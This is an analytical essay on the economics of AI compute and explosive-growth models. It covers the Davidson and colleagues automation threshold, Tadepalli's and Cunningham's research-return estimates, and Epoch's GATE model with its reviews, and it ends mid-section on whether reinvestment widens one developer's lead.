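Revenue per dollar of compute diverged in 2026 between the two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grew about threefold a year, so its revenue per dollar of compute barely changed. Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year, while its third-quarter revenue was roughly 12 times that of a year earlier, which implies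 that its revenue per dollar of compute about tripled.

More recent figures are weaker. Anthropic's ratio fell between the second and third quarters, though partly because of expensive short-term contracts. OpenAI's revenue was about the same in late November as two months before. If its compute kept growing threefold a year, its revenue per unit of compute dropped by about a sixth. A disappointing model release and competition from Google could explain that drop without a general decline in what compute can earn.

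Total spending is a better guide, since it doesn't change when customers switch between developers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of a unit of AI computing is falling rapidly while usage grows even faster, so spending keeps rising. In the formula, an input whose share of income rises as it gets cheaper has an elasticity above one. Jones and Tonetti found the reverse for computers since 2000. Both findings can hold if ordinary computers mostly got better at a fixed set of tasks while AI is moving into new ones. Computers also moved into new tasks in the late 1990s, and their share rose then too. By the same reasoning, AI's share could start falling once the easily automated tasks run out.

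Developers' internal use of AI points the same way but is weaker evidence. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, so researchers evidently still find uses for more AI labour. But they don't pay those prices themselves, and the figure doesn't measure how much more research they finish.

### What today's prices say about a much larger stock

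In the first table, each of the three economies produces 1 unit of output from 1 unit of compute, and additional compute initially adds output at a rate of half a unit per unit. At 1.1 units of compute, their outputs differ by less than 0.2 percent, but at 100 units, one economy produces 15 times as much as another. An investor who knew today's rent on compute exactly could not tell which of the three economies it came from.

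Rents over a longer period could be better evidence, if they covered a large increase in compute and if someone could separate out the effect of better software. Chips already on order will provide part of that evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million advanced AI agents at once. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 145 million to 750 million full-time workers, or roughly 0.9 to 4.5 times the American labour force. If rents stay high with that much AI labour available, a steep decline in the value of compute will look much less likely.

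Even then, an economy growing 30 percent a year for 20 years would have 190 times as much compute as it started with. Most of that growth would be outside the range that rents in 2027 could measure. Jones and Tonetti's simulations have the same problem. In their slower scenario, an economy in which machines eventually do every task and one in which people permanently keep a few tasks follow almost the same path for 75 years. Prices and growth rates respond to the tasks AI can do now, and the last few tasks have little effect on them until compute has taken over nearly all the others.

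## How better software and chips strengthen the loop

So far, each dollar saved has mostly bought more of the same compute, and any improvement in software or chips has come from outside the loop. But AI workers can also do research. If some improve software, every installed chip does more work, and if others design better chips, each later dollar buys more computing. In this technology loop, AI's improvements raise its own capacity for research.

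AI already does part of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, since much of it may improve nothing. Economists instead ask how much a technology improves when more effort goes into improving it.

### Software research with a fixed stock of chips

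Take a developer that buys no new compute and uses AI for all of its software research. The number of AI researchers it can run is its compute, C, times the efficiency of its software, S. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, gives the usual formula for progress in this case, which can be written as

growth rate of S = k × (C × S)^λ / S^β

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Since C is fixed, the growth rate rises with S if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the total research effort that people and machines have put into it.

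Suppose software efficiency triples in the first year, a continuous growth rate of 110 percent, and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and the earlier blow-up formula gives a singularity after about nine years. If λ is 0.51, r is 1.02 and the singularity comes after 91 years. If λ is below 0.5, progress slows every year, even though the number of machine researchers keeps growing.

When AI does a fraction f of the research tasks, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by 2^f, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one. The condition for acceleration becomes f × r > 1. With half the tasks automated, r would have to exceed 2.

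### The condition for the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the technology loop with the reinvestment loop. It defines growth as explosive when its rate keeps rising, rather than using the 30 percent threshold.

In the model, AI works in four places. The quantity of AI labour increases when people spend more output on compute, when a dollar buys more computing, or when software gets more work out of each chip. The table shows the effects of a 1 percent rise in AI labour. In each row, f is the fraction of the tasks now done by people that AI takes over.

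| Where AI works | Percentage gain | What improves | Multiplier on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | fY | Output | 1 |
| Software research | fS × rS | Work done by each chip | about 1 |
| Chip research | fH × rH | Computing power per dollar | 5 |
| Research on all other technology | fA × rA/(1−a) | Output | 0.53 |

The last row includes the capital share a because better technology raises output, and people save part of the extra output to build more ordinary capital. With a labour share (1−a) of 0.6 and a return rA of 0.32, the multiplier is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. The same build-up of ordinary capital explains why the multiplier for goods is 1, although labour earns only 60 percent of income.

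Adding up the four gains gives the condition for growth to accelerate:

fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−a) > 1

If the sum is 1.2, a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further 1.2 percent increase, then 1.44 percent, and so on. If it is 0.8, each increase is smaller than the last and the effect dies out.

Because fY can't exceed 1, automating the production of goods can at most bring the economy to the threshold, where growth is constant, as in the AK model. Acceleration has to come from research, and research on ordinary technology would not be enough by itself, since it contributes only 0.53 even when AI does all of it.

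If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 13 percent, because the multipliers add up to 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53 = 7.53 and 1/7.53 is about 0.13. If only chip research were automated, the share would have to reach 20 percent, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of goods. The multipliers imply five times, and ten is roughly the ratio between chip research and research on other technology.

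Adding a fixed input that earns 10 percent of income raises the threshold only to 14 percent. If the input takes its share from labour, the multiplier for goods falls from 1 to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and the total becomes 7.37. A fixed input of this size eventually stopped growth in the last section, where technology was constant, but here better chips and software more than offset it.

Partial automation raises growth well before it reaches the threshold. In models of this kind, long-run growth originally comes from a rising number of human workers and researchers, and the loops amplify it. If the same fraction f of tasks is automated in every sector, the loops multiply this growth by (1−f)/(1−7.53f).

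| Share of tasks automated in all four places | Long-run growth, relative to no automation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 4% | 1.4 |
| 8% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 12% | 9 |

Davidson and colleagues likewise report that growth doubles at about 8 percent. The last few points of automation before the threshold have by far the largest effect, so a small error in measuring f would matter a lot there.

### A singularity in six years

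In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks everywhere else. The sum is then 1.33 (1.00 from software, 0.25 from chip research, 0.05 from goods and 0.03 from other research), and output in the model becomes infinite within about six years.

Reinvesting extra output in compute therefore plays a small part in this scenario. Only the last two contributions, 0.08 in total, work by making the economy richer. The chip contribution still depends on spending, because a better design adds no compute until someone buys the chips, but that spending doesn't have to grow. Even with 13 percent automation everywhere, higher output supplies only about a fifth of the loop's strength, while chip research supplies two thirds.

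The saving rate doesn't appear in the condition, because the condition concerns percentage responses. If people invested half as much, growth would still accelerate as long as investment covered depreciation, but later and from a smaller stock of compute. The saving rate therefore affects the six-year figure but not the 13 percent threshold.

Returns to research matter for both software and chips. Davidson and colleagues base their estimate of the return to chip research on six decades in which computing became steadily cheaper. People made those gains over many generations of chip factories, and AI researchers may find further gains harder to achieve. The next table shows the effect of a lower return.

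| Return in chip research | Automation needed everywhere | Automation needed if only chip research is automated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 28% | 100% |

Even at a return of 1, the six-year scenario would pass the threshold, with a sum of 1.13. It is more sensitive to the return in software research, which must be at least 0.67 if the other numbers stay the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of this return. The central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, but some of the ranges extend down to about 0.5. A software return of 1 is a fair guess, but nobody can yet rule out a return below 0.67.

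The thresholds look low partly because they count only fully automated tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of one, AI that did 13 percent of all workers' tasks would also earn 13 percent of all pay, or about 8 percent of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of less than 0.4 percent of American GDP. Even if they captured only a tenth of the value of the work their AI did, that work would be worth only about 4 percent of GDP. This estimate leaves out Google and other sellers, but it also compares worldwide sales with one country's output. Automation of software research is probably far ahead of the average. If AI did half of that research, the threshold for the other three places would be 7.7 percent.

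The model also treats the automated shares as fixed inputs. The six years begin when AI can do all software research, and the model does not estimate when that will happen or how much it will cost to get there.

### How quickly the loop can turn

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a more basic objection to extrapolating from past returns. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. The standard formula leaves this out and implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at once, but at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort people can use.

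Growth then depends on how fast this limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly than the technology, automation might raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so historical returns are weak evidence about this one. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

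The objection lowers the value of reinvesting in very large numbers of AI researchers. A developer might get more from a thousand well-coordinated researchers than from a million that repeat each other's experiments. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and results without years of training, but Trammell regards this as a one-time gain.

The time each trip round the loop takes also limits growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a model reaches infinity at a finite date only if the trips shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The next takes one year, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every trip took at least a month, at most 48 would fit into four years, and speed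 would still be finite at the end, however large each gain was.

Growth could still be faster than exponential. If each trip around the loop adds the square of the current level, a level of 2 becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806. But a trip through chip factories and construction sites takes at least months or years, so the literal singularity in such models can't happen. The six-year result is better read as a prediction of very rapid growth that would hit these limits before the sixth year ended.

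### When research tasks are complements

The condition fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−a) > 1 assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If tasks are harder to substitute than that, the tasks left to people slow overall growth, as in the weak-links argument. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that each additional AI worker would then add less, but they show that AI can offset this drag if it takes over new tasks fast enough.

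Tadepalli finds that when compute and the number of people are fixed, progress in software research accelerates only if two conditions hold. The efficiency of AI must grow faster than research effort has grown in the past, which is the old condition that r exceed one. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink faster than (1−σ) times the past growth rate of research effort, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

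Staff numbers at leading developers, a proxy for research effort, have grown about 2.4-fold a year. To match that growth through automation alone, the human-only share of tasks would have to fall by about 28 percent a year with Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, or by 58 percent a year if tasks could not replace each other at all.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the fall in the human-only share indirectly. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses how long people took to do METR's 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to more compute.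 On these numbers, software progress alone cuts the human-only share by about 69 percent a year, well above what the condition requires.

I would not put much weight on that figure as a measure of all research, because METR's tasks have clear end points and choosing which question to study usually doesn't.

 

The efficiency condition is much closer to its threshold. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07. At that return, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the condition requires more than 2 times. In 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time, and the efficiency condition is the harder one to meet in 80 percent of draws. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are judgements based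 on noisy and partly outdated evidence.

Tadepalli keeps compute fixed, assuming that an explosion would be too quick for new chips to matter. If it took several years, reinvestment would help where the model is weakest. Buying chips increases the number of AI researchers, as better efficiency does. For example, a return of 0.9 in software research falls short of the threshold of 1 when compute is fixed. Under the condition of Davidson and colleagues, 5 percent automation outside software research would raise the sum to 1.23.

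### How strong the loops are now

Cunningham and colleagues model AI's capabilities separately from the efficiency of its software, and let higher capabilities pay for more compute. Their condition uses the following percentage effects.

| Symbol | A 1 percent increase in | Raises |
|---|---|---|
| x | AI capabilities | The speed of software progress |
| v | Software efficiency | Capabilities |
| y | Capabilities | Output, or one firm's revenue |
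| t | Training compute | Capabilities |
| n | Data | Capabilities |
| m | Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers | The speed of software progress |

With β again standing for how quickly ideas get harder to find, capabilities accelerate without outside help if

xv/β + y(t + n) + yvm/β > 1

The term xv/β represents the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms. The term y(t + n) represents better AI earning money that pays for larger training runs and yields more data. The term yvm/β represents that money paying for research compute, which speeds up the search for algorithms. If better AI earned nothing extra, y would be zero and only the software loop would remain. The formula assumes that compute and data grow in proportion to output.

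Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the software loop, for simplicity and because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so doubling the effort doubles efficiency. To keep the loop going, the 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise effort by about 15 percent.

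The estimated productivity gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded. This is based on Opus 4.8 scoring 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and on reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would be only about 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

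The required gain is as uncertain as the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several such estimates, and the required gain changes a lot if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Required research gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

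At the highest estimate, a 9 percent gain would be enough. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Two of the paper's authors write in the same note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The economic loops omitted from the calibration could make up the difference. At 9 percent per point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the other two terms would have to supply 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training compute raises capabilities as much as software does. Under that assumption, training compute alone would supply the 0.4 if each point increased spending on compute by about 6 percent. Over 16 points, spending would nearly triple. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and those 16 points were gained in less than two years.

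This rough calculation probably overstates the strength of the loop. Revenue also grows because customers get used to AI, and each company's gains come partly from its rivals. Most of the money developers spend has come from investors, who may stop investing before revenue catches up with spending. The evidence for the economy as a whole is much weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

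AI might also improve mainly at AI research, which is easy to check automatically, and much less at the varied work that customers pay for. Software progress could then accelerate while y stayed small, and developers would need outside money to fund the loop. Some gains would also run out. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

The software loop also may not go far without new compute, because past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capabilities equal training compute times the smaller of software quality and training compute. With both at 10, capabilities are 100. Raising software quality to 100 changes nothing, but raising compute to 100 as well takes capabilities to 10,000. Developers would then need the compute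 that reinvestment buys in order to benefit from their own research. But researchers may have found algorithms that favor large runs only because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found other kinds if it hadn't.

### Data as a product of growth

The symbol n stands for data, whose effect on capabilities nobody has measured well. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies how an economy produces data. When people or machines do a task, they leave records, such as call transcripts or legal files, that developers can use to train AI for it. Better-trained AI takes over more tasks and improves at those it already does, which raises output and creates more data.

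With a fixed stock of capital, this loop is slow. The share of tasks that people do keeps falling, but it follows a power law with a long tail. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, an economy that reached 10 percent after ten years would need another 90 years to reach 1 percent. Machines could do many of the remaining tasks, but with little data they would do them so inefficiently that people would still be cheaper.

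Saving changes the result because data raise A, the output per dollar of capital in the growth rate sA − d, and the higher output pays for more capital, which produces more data. If each tenfold increase in output raises A by 26 percent, then in the earlier example with 25 percent saving and 20 percent depreciation, capital grows 30 percent a year at first, 43 percent after output has grown tenfold, and 59 percent after it has grown a hundredfold. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output in their model becomes infinite at a finite date, although data alone or capital alone would produce only finite growth.

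The proof holds even if tasks are strong complements and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. Nordhaus needed an elasticity of substitution above one for a similar result. In this model, the elasticity between people and machines can be low at any given moment, because tasks keep moving from people to machines as data accumulate, until human work hardly limits output.

The model describes a theoretical possibility and does not estimate timing. It assumes that data never lose their value and that all producers of a task share them freely, but real companies keep their data private. If a hundred equal firms did so, each could learn from only a hundredth of the total. That would lower A and delay the acceleration, and could prevent it altogether if machines then produced too little to replace themselves.

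## What the large simulations find

The condition for accelerating growth in the last section takes the share of tasks that AI does as given. In practice, that share would rise as people spent more on AI, and automation would in turn make them richer and able to spend more. Two computer models simulate this cycle year by year. Davidson built one in 2023, and Epoch AI released the other, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in 2025.

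### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating the tasks and could do it within a year. AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

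Davidson measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that AI able to do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of tasks, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

Spending can rise very quickly at first because it starts from a small base. If the largest training run uses 1 percent of the world's AI chips, developers could make it up to 100 times larger without anyone building another chip. People can also devote a growing share of output to AI, but once that share reaches a ceiling, spending grows only as fast as output. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year once developers can't raise the largest run's share of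 the world's chips. Crossing the gap takes about eight years in that calculation.

This calculation leaves out automation. In the full model, output rises as AI does more tasks, so a constant share of output pays for more compute. AI also takes over part of the research on software and chips.

| Version | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no automation | 8 |
| Full model, no automation | 12 |
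| Full model with automation | 5 |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The full model without automation is slower than the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the software Epoch wrote to run these simulations. A tenth of the runs with uncertain inputs take less than 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5 years.

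The results depend mostly on how much compute full automation requires. If it requires relatively little, the gap is small, and the largest training run still uses few of the world's chips when developers start to cross it. They could then cross most of the gap just by using more of the existing chips. The simulations that take less than a year do so mainly because of this and because AI already does much of the research, so reinvested output contributes little to their speed. Davidson also left out delays in training and deploying AI. After adjusting for this and other omissions by judgement, he kept his median at three years but put a 10 percent chance on more than 20 years.

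### GATE's three modules

Davidson assumed how quickly investment would grow. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses the investment that is best for the average household over its whole future. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules.

The AI development module turns spending into effective compute. The planner can buy chips and chip factories, or pay for research on chips or software. About 30 percent of the compute stock drops out of use each year.

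Compute also becomes much more expensive when the planner buys it quickly. The cost formula is similar to the earlier one for adjustment costs, but much steeper. The table uses the default settings.

| Equipment added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per dollar of ordinary capital | Cost per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10.00 |

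Epoch assumes that when compute is added quickly, its cost rises with the fourth power of the amount added, so spending 16 times as much adds only about twice as much compute. It chose this steep curve because chip factories take about two years to build and need specialised machines and materials, but it has no direct estimate of the exponent.

The automation module uses effective compute to determine the share of tasks that AI can do. AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task. AI workers run on the compute that isn't used for training. The hardest tasks take a billion times as much compute per worker as the easiest. With 2025 hardware and software, one AI worker on the hardest task would need about $1 million of chips, far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000,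 but research lowers the cost.

The macroeconomic module combines AI workers, people and ordinary capital into output. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, so the tasks left to people limit how much the automated ones can raise output. By default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks.

The planner then divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research. It follows the household saving rule described earlier, with an impatience of 5 percent and a theta of 1.45. Under that rule, it accepts consumption growth of 20 percent a year only if investment returns about 34 percent a year. Because the planner knows how automation will unfold, it can invest heavily long before AI generates any income.

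### Growth in GATE

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) finds that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth exceeds 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. The simulated economy reaches 23 percent growth in 2027.

The formula for combining tasks helps explain why partial automation has such a large effect. The next table shows the largest factor by which unlimited AI workers could multiply the economy's combined labour, compared with having no AI.

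| Share of tasks AI can do | Workers move to other tasks | Workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 |

An economy that achieves most of a 2.5-fold increase within a few years grows very fast, even though people still do 70 percent of the tasks. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the maximum increase at 50 percent automation would be 2.7-fold instead of 5.8-fold. Potlogea and Ho found that even bottlenecks much stronger than their default usually did not prevent large accelerations.

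They also tested three optional settings that slow growth. The first stops workers from moving to other tasks, as in the last column. The second makes the planner uncertain how far automation can go. In their test, the planner assigns a 50 percent chance to AI never doing more than 30 percent of tasks, and learns the truth only as AI gets past that point. The third represents research whose benefits go partly to rivals and customers, by having the planner act as if only a tenth of its research spending had any effect.

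With all three settings on, the economy grows 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho considered 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and advised against reading the model's numbers as forecasts. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. They point out that output would have to rise by about that much on average across all sectors, including housing, mining and cleaning. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic settings that Epoch's website allowed, the model still showed world output growing 10 percent in 2030.

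Benzell's test weakens the claim that the results are robust. GATE assumes that AI can do every task, including physical ones, once it has enough compute, and the website caps how much compute this can require. Varying the other settings changes when growth takes off but doesn't test whether it will.

### Why the planner wants $25 trillion

According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The five large technology companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's study spent just over $400 billion on all their capital projects that year, about a sixtieth as much.

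The planner spends so much because full automation is worth so much. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do most of their work. If automation were worth $50 trillion a year, getting it six months sooner would be worth $25 trillion, before discounting for the wait. Steep adjustment costs add to the spending by making speed expensive, but the planner still finds it worthwhile.

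Potlogea and Ho discuss two explanations for the gap between the planner and real investors. The world may be investing far too little in AI, or the model may leave out something that investors know. They think the results are at least some evidence of underinvestment, but add that the harms of AI development count against investing more.

Investors might hold back because they expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, because robots may turn out to be expensive, or because they dislike unfamiliar risks and follow each other. Potlogea and Ho also considered whether investors hold back because they capture too little of the value. When they included research benefits that go to others, initial investment barely changed. Adding uncertainty reduced initial investment to about 15 percent of output, or roughly $16 trillion, still about 40 times what the five companies spent.

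But the setting for uncaptured benefits is a weak test. In GATE, doubling research spending speeds up progress in chips or software by only about 10 percent, so a planner who believes that a tenth of its research spending counts expects progress to be only about 28 percent slower. The setting also applies only to research. For chips, the main target of the investment boom, the planner still counts the full value of what they produce, whereas a real developer counts only the part it captures.

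The assumption about physical work probably matters even more. Epoch AI noted in *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, that AI without a body would need robots and other equipment to replace people in many tasks. It gave the planner's immediate spending of 20 percent of world output, the figure at the time, as an example of an unrealistic result. If robots are slow to arrive, the $50 trillion payoff comes later and the planner has less reason to spend early.

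Most of the gap is more likely to come from the model than from investors' caution. Investors may have been too cautious in 2025, since the five companies' capital spending is projected to roughly double in 2026, but even the doubled figure is only about 3 percent of what GATE's planner spent in 2025.

### What the reviewers objected to

Epoch AI published two reviews of GATE. In one, the economist Ben Golub praised its distinction between better software, which helps all existing chips, and better hardware, which helps only new ones. He recommended publishing the paper.

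His main objection was that GATE treats the elasticity of substitution as a constant. As AI improves, it may go from doing routine work for experts to managing or replacing them, so it could at first raise the value of human experts and later lower it. He thought a changing elasticity could alter many of the model's qualitative predictions. He also disliked the idea that an economy accumulates AI workers. In his view, it accumulates software and specialised capital, and people switch individual AI workers on and off as needed.

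Golub also questioned whether developers invest too little in research. They don't receive all of its benefits, but they don't bear all of its dangers either. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, they might even spend too much to strengthen their claim to later profits. Benzell worries less about total spending than about waste, because rival developers each train similar models, while GATE has one planner and one series of training runs. He would divide GATE's training compute by five to account for five leading developers. This could delay automation but not necessarily prevent it, because effective compute grows so fast in GATE.

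Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the other review, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money earned from automation pays for chip factories. But he called its assumptions about some of the most important questions "fatal". As far as he could tell, the model left out AI that works faster or better than people, which could speed up research and factory construction. Even its preset for very fast progress was much less aggressive than the outcome he considered most typical.

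The reason is that GATE measures research effort in dollars. AI researchers don't appear in the formulas, so automation speeds up research only by making the world richer. If output and research spending both rose tenfold, chips and software would improve only about 38 percent faster. GATE therefore mainly tests the reinvestment loop. In Davidson's model, AI does part of the research directly, so the technology loop plays a much larger role.

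Potlogea and Ho accept this. They calculate that GATE could produce the kind of software explosion Greenblatt has in mind only if the whole economy grew more than 1,000 percent a year. They reply to the critics in general that GATE leaves out some forces that would speed growth and others that would slow it, so confident sceptics and confident optimists are both probably wrong. They also warn that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would mean choosing the answer in advance.

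That warning is fair, but the omissions don't necessarily cancel out. Accounting for the missing robots would slow growth in the first few years, while accounting for the missing AI researchers could speed it up after research is automated, so averaging the two effects would describe neither period well.

Benzell's objection is more relevant to the reinvestment loop. He wants users to set the saving rate directly. GATE replaces all savers with one patient planner, representing a household that owns everything, so it can't show how saving changes when income moves from workers to owners of capital or when governments run large deficits. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the loop can finance itself.

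### What GATE leaves out

*GATE* lists several other limits. The model has no competing companies, so it can't show a developer holding back a product or racing a rival. It also has no prices, wages or interest rates, so bond yields can't serve as a check on it.

Technology outside AI never improves in GATE. AI can run a factory, but it can't invent a better production process. Epoch left out such progress partly because, with many settings, it would make output infinite at a finite date, which the planner's calculation can't handle. Epoch regards the omission as a reason to think the model understates growth.

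The module for AI development doesn't include data as an input, so a shortage of training data can't slow automation in the model. This omission could matter most for physical work, where robots have to collect data by trial and error. The model also treats all improvements in algorithms alike. An improvement that halves the cost of a task AI can already do counts as progress towards tasks it can't do, although making translation cheaper does little to help AI do plumbing.

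GATE is least reliable around and after full automation. By then, AI workers and ordinary capital accumulate together, as in an AK economy, and growth levels off. Epoch AI wants to test whether growth would still level off if AI also improved other technologies. Benzell thinks the model's output figures are no longer meaningful by that stage. For some settings, the program that solves the model may also stop at a plan that is not the best one, so Epoch's guide advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a surprising result holds.

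### Investment that falls before it rises

DICE-AI, the climate model by Ye and colleagues, also uses a planner, but its optimal AI investment rate is only a few percent of output, and that rate falls before it rises.

In DICE-AI, a separate sector uses capital and a fixed fraction of the workforce to produce AI services. These services speed up the growth of technology in the rest of the economy and, by automating tasks, raise capital's share of income.

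AI's effect on technology is strongest at the start. As technology improves, new ideas become harder to find, so the same amount of AI adds less to growth. If this were AI's only effect, the planner would invest most at the beginning and then gradually cut back.

Automation, by contrast, becomes more valuable over time, as capital's share of income rises slowly with the expansion of AI services and the full benefit takes decades to arrive. If automation were AI's only effect, the best investment rate would generally rise over time. With both effects, the falling value of research dominates at first and the growing value of automation dominates later. In the case modelled on earlier information technology, with weak climate policy, the rate climbs from 1.96 percent of output in 2050 to 3.3 percent in 2100.

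The planner in GATE invests about ten times as large a share from the start because it expects AI to replace people completely. In DICE-AI, capital's share of income approaches a ceiling, so people remain necessary and diminishing returns never disappear. The planner there has no distant payoff of $50 trillion a year to justify investing sooner.

The growth rates in DICE-AI are mostly inputs too. Ye and colleagues chose the strength of AI's effects to match published estimates in one case, where output per person grows 2.1 percent a year, and past industrial revolutions in the other, where its growth rate reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. Without AI, the rate in 2100 is 1.8 percent. DICE-AI therefore gives no independent evidence against explosive growth, just as GATE gives little evidence that AI will be able to do every task.

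Both models suggest that a boom in AI investment can take resources from the rest of the economy before it makes people richer. In DICE-AI's more optimistic case, AI draws so much money from ordinary investment early on that the ordinary capital stock shrinks. GATE's planner also moves resources from ordinary capital to chips and data centres while AI still produces little. Furman's figures suggest that a mild version of this has begun in the United States.

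## Whether reinvestment widens one developer's lead

GATE and DICE-AI each have a single planner, so neither can show whether reinvestment widens one AI developer's lead over the others. A developer that earns more can buy more compute, but its rivals reinvest too, so its lead grows only if its compute grows faster than theirs.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose one company has $20 billion of compute, its rival has $10 billion, and both double their compute every year. After four years they have $320 billion and $160 billion. The gap in dollars is 16 times larger, but the leader still has twice as much compute as its rival. That ratio rises only if the leader grows at a higher rate. If the leader grows 100 percent a year and the rival 60 percent, the ratio rises 25 percent a year, from 2 to about 4.9 after four years.

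In the AK model the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so reinvestment alone keeps the ratio constant. A lead feeds itself only if being bigger makes a company grow faster. Davidson uses a simple formula for this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

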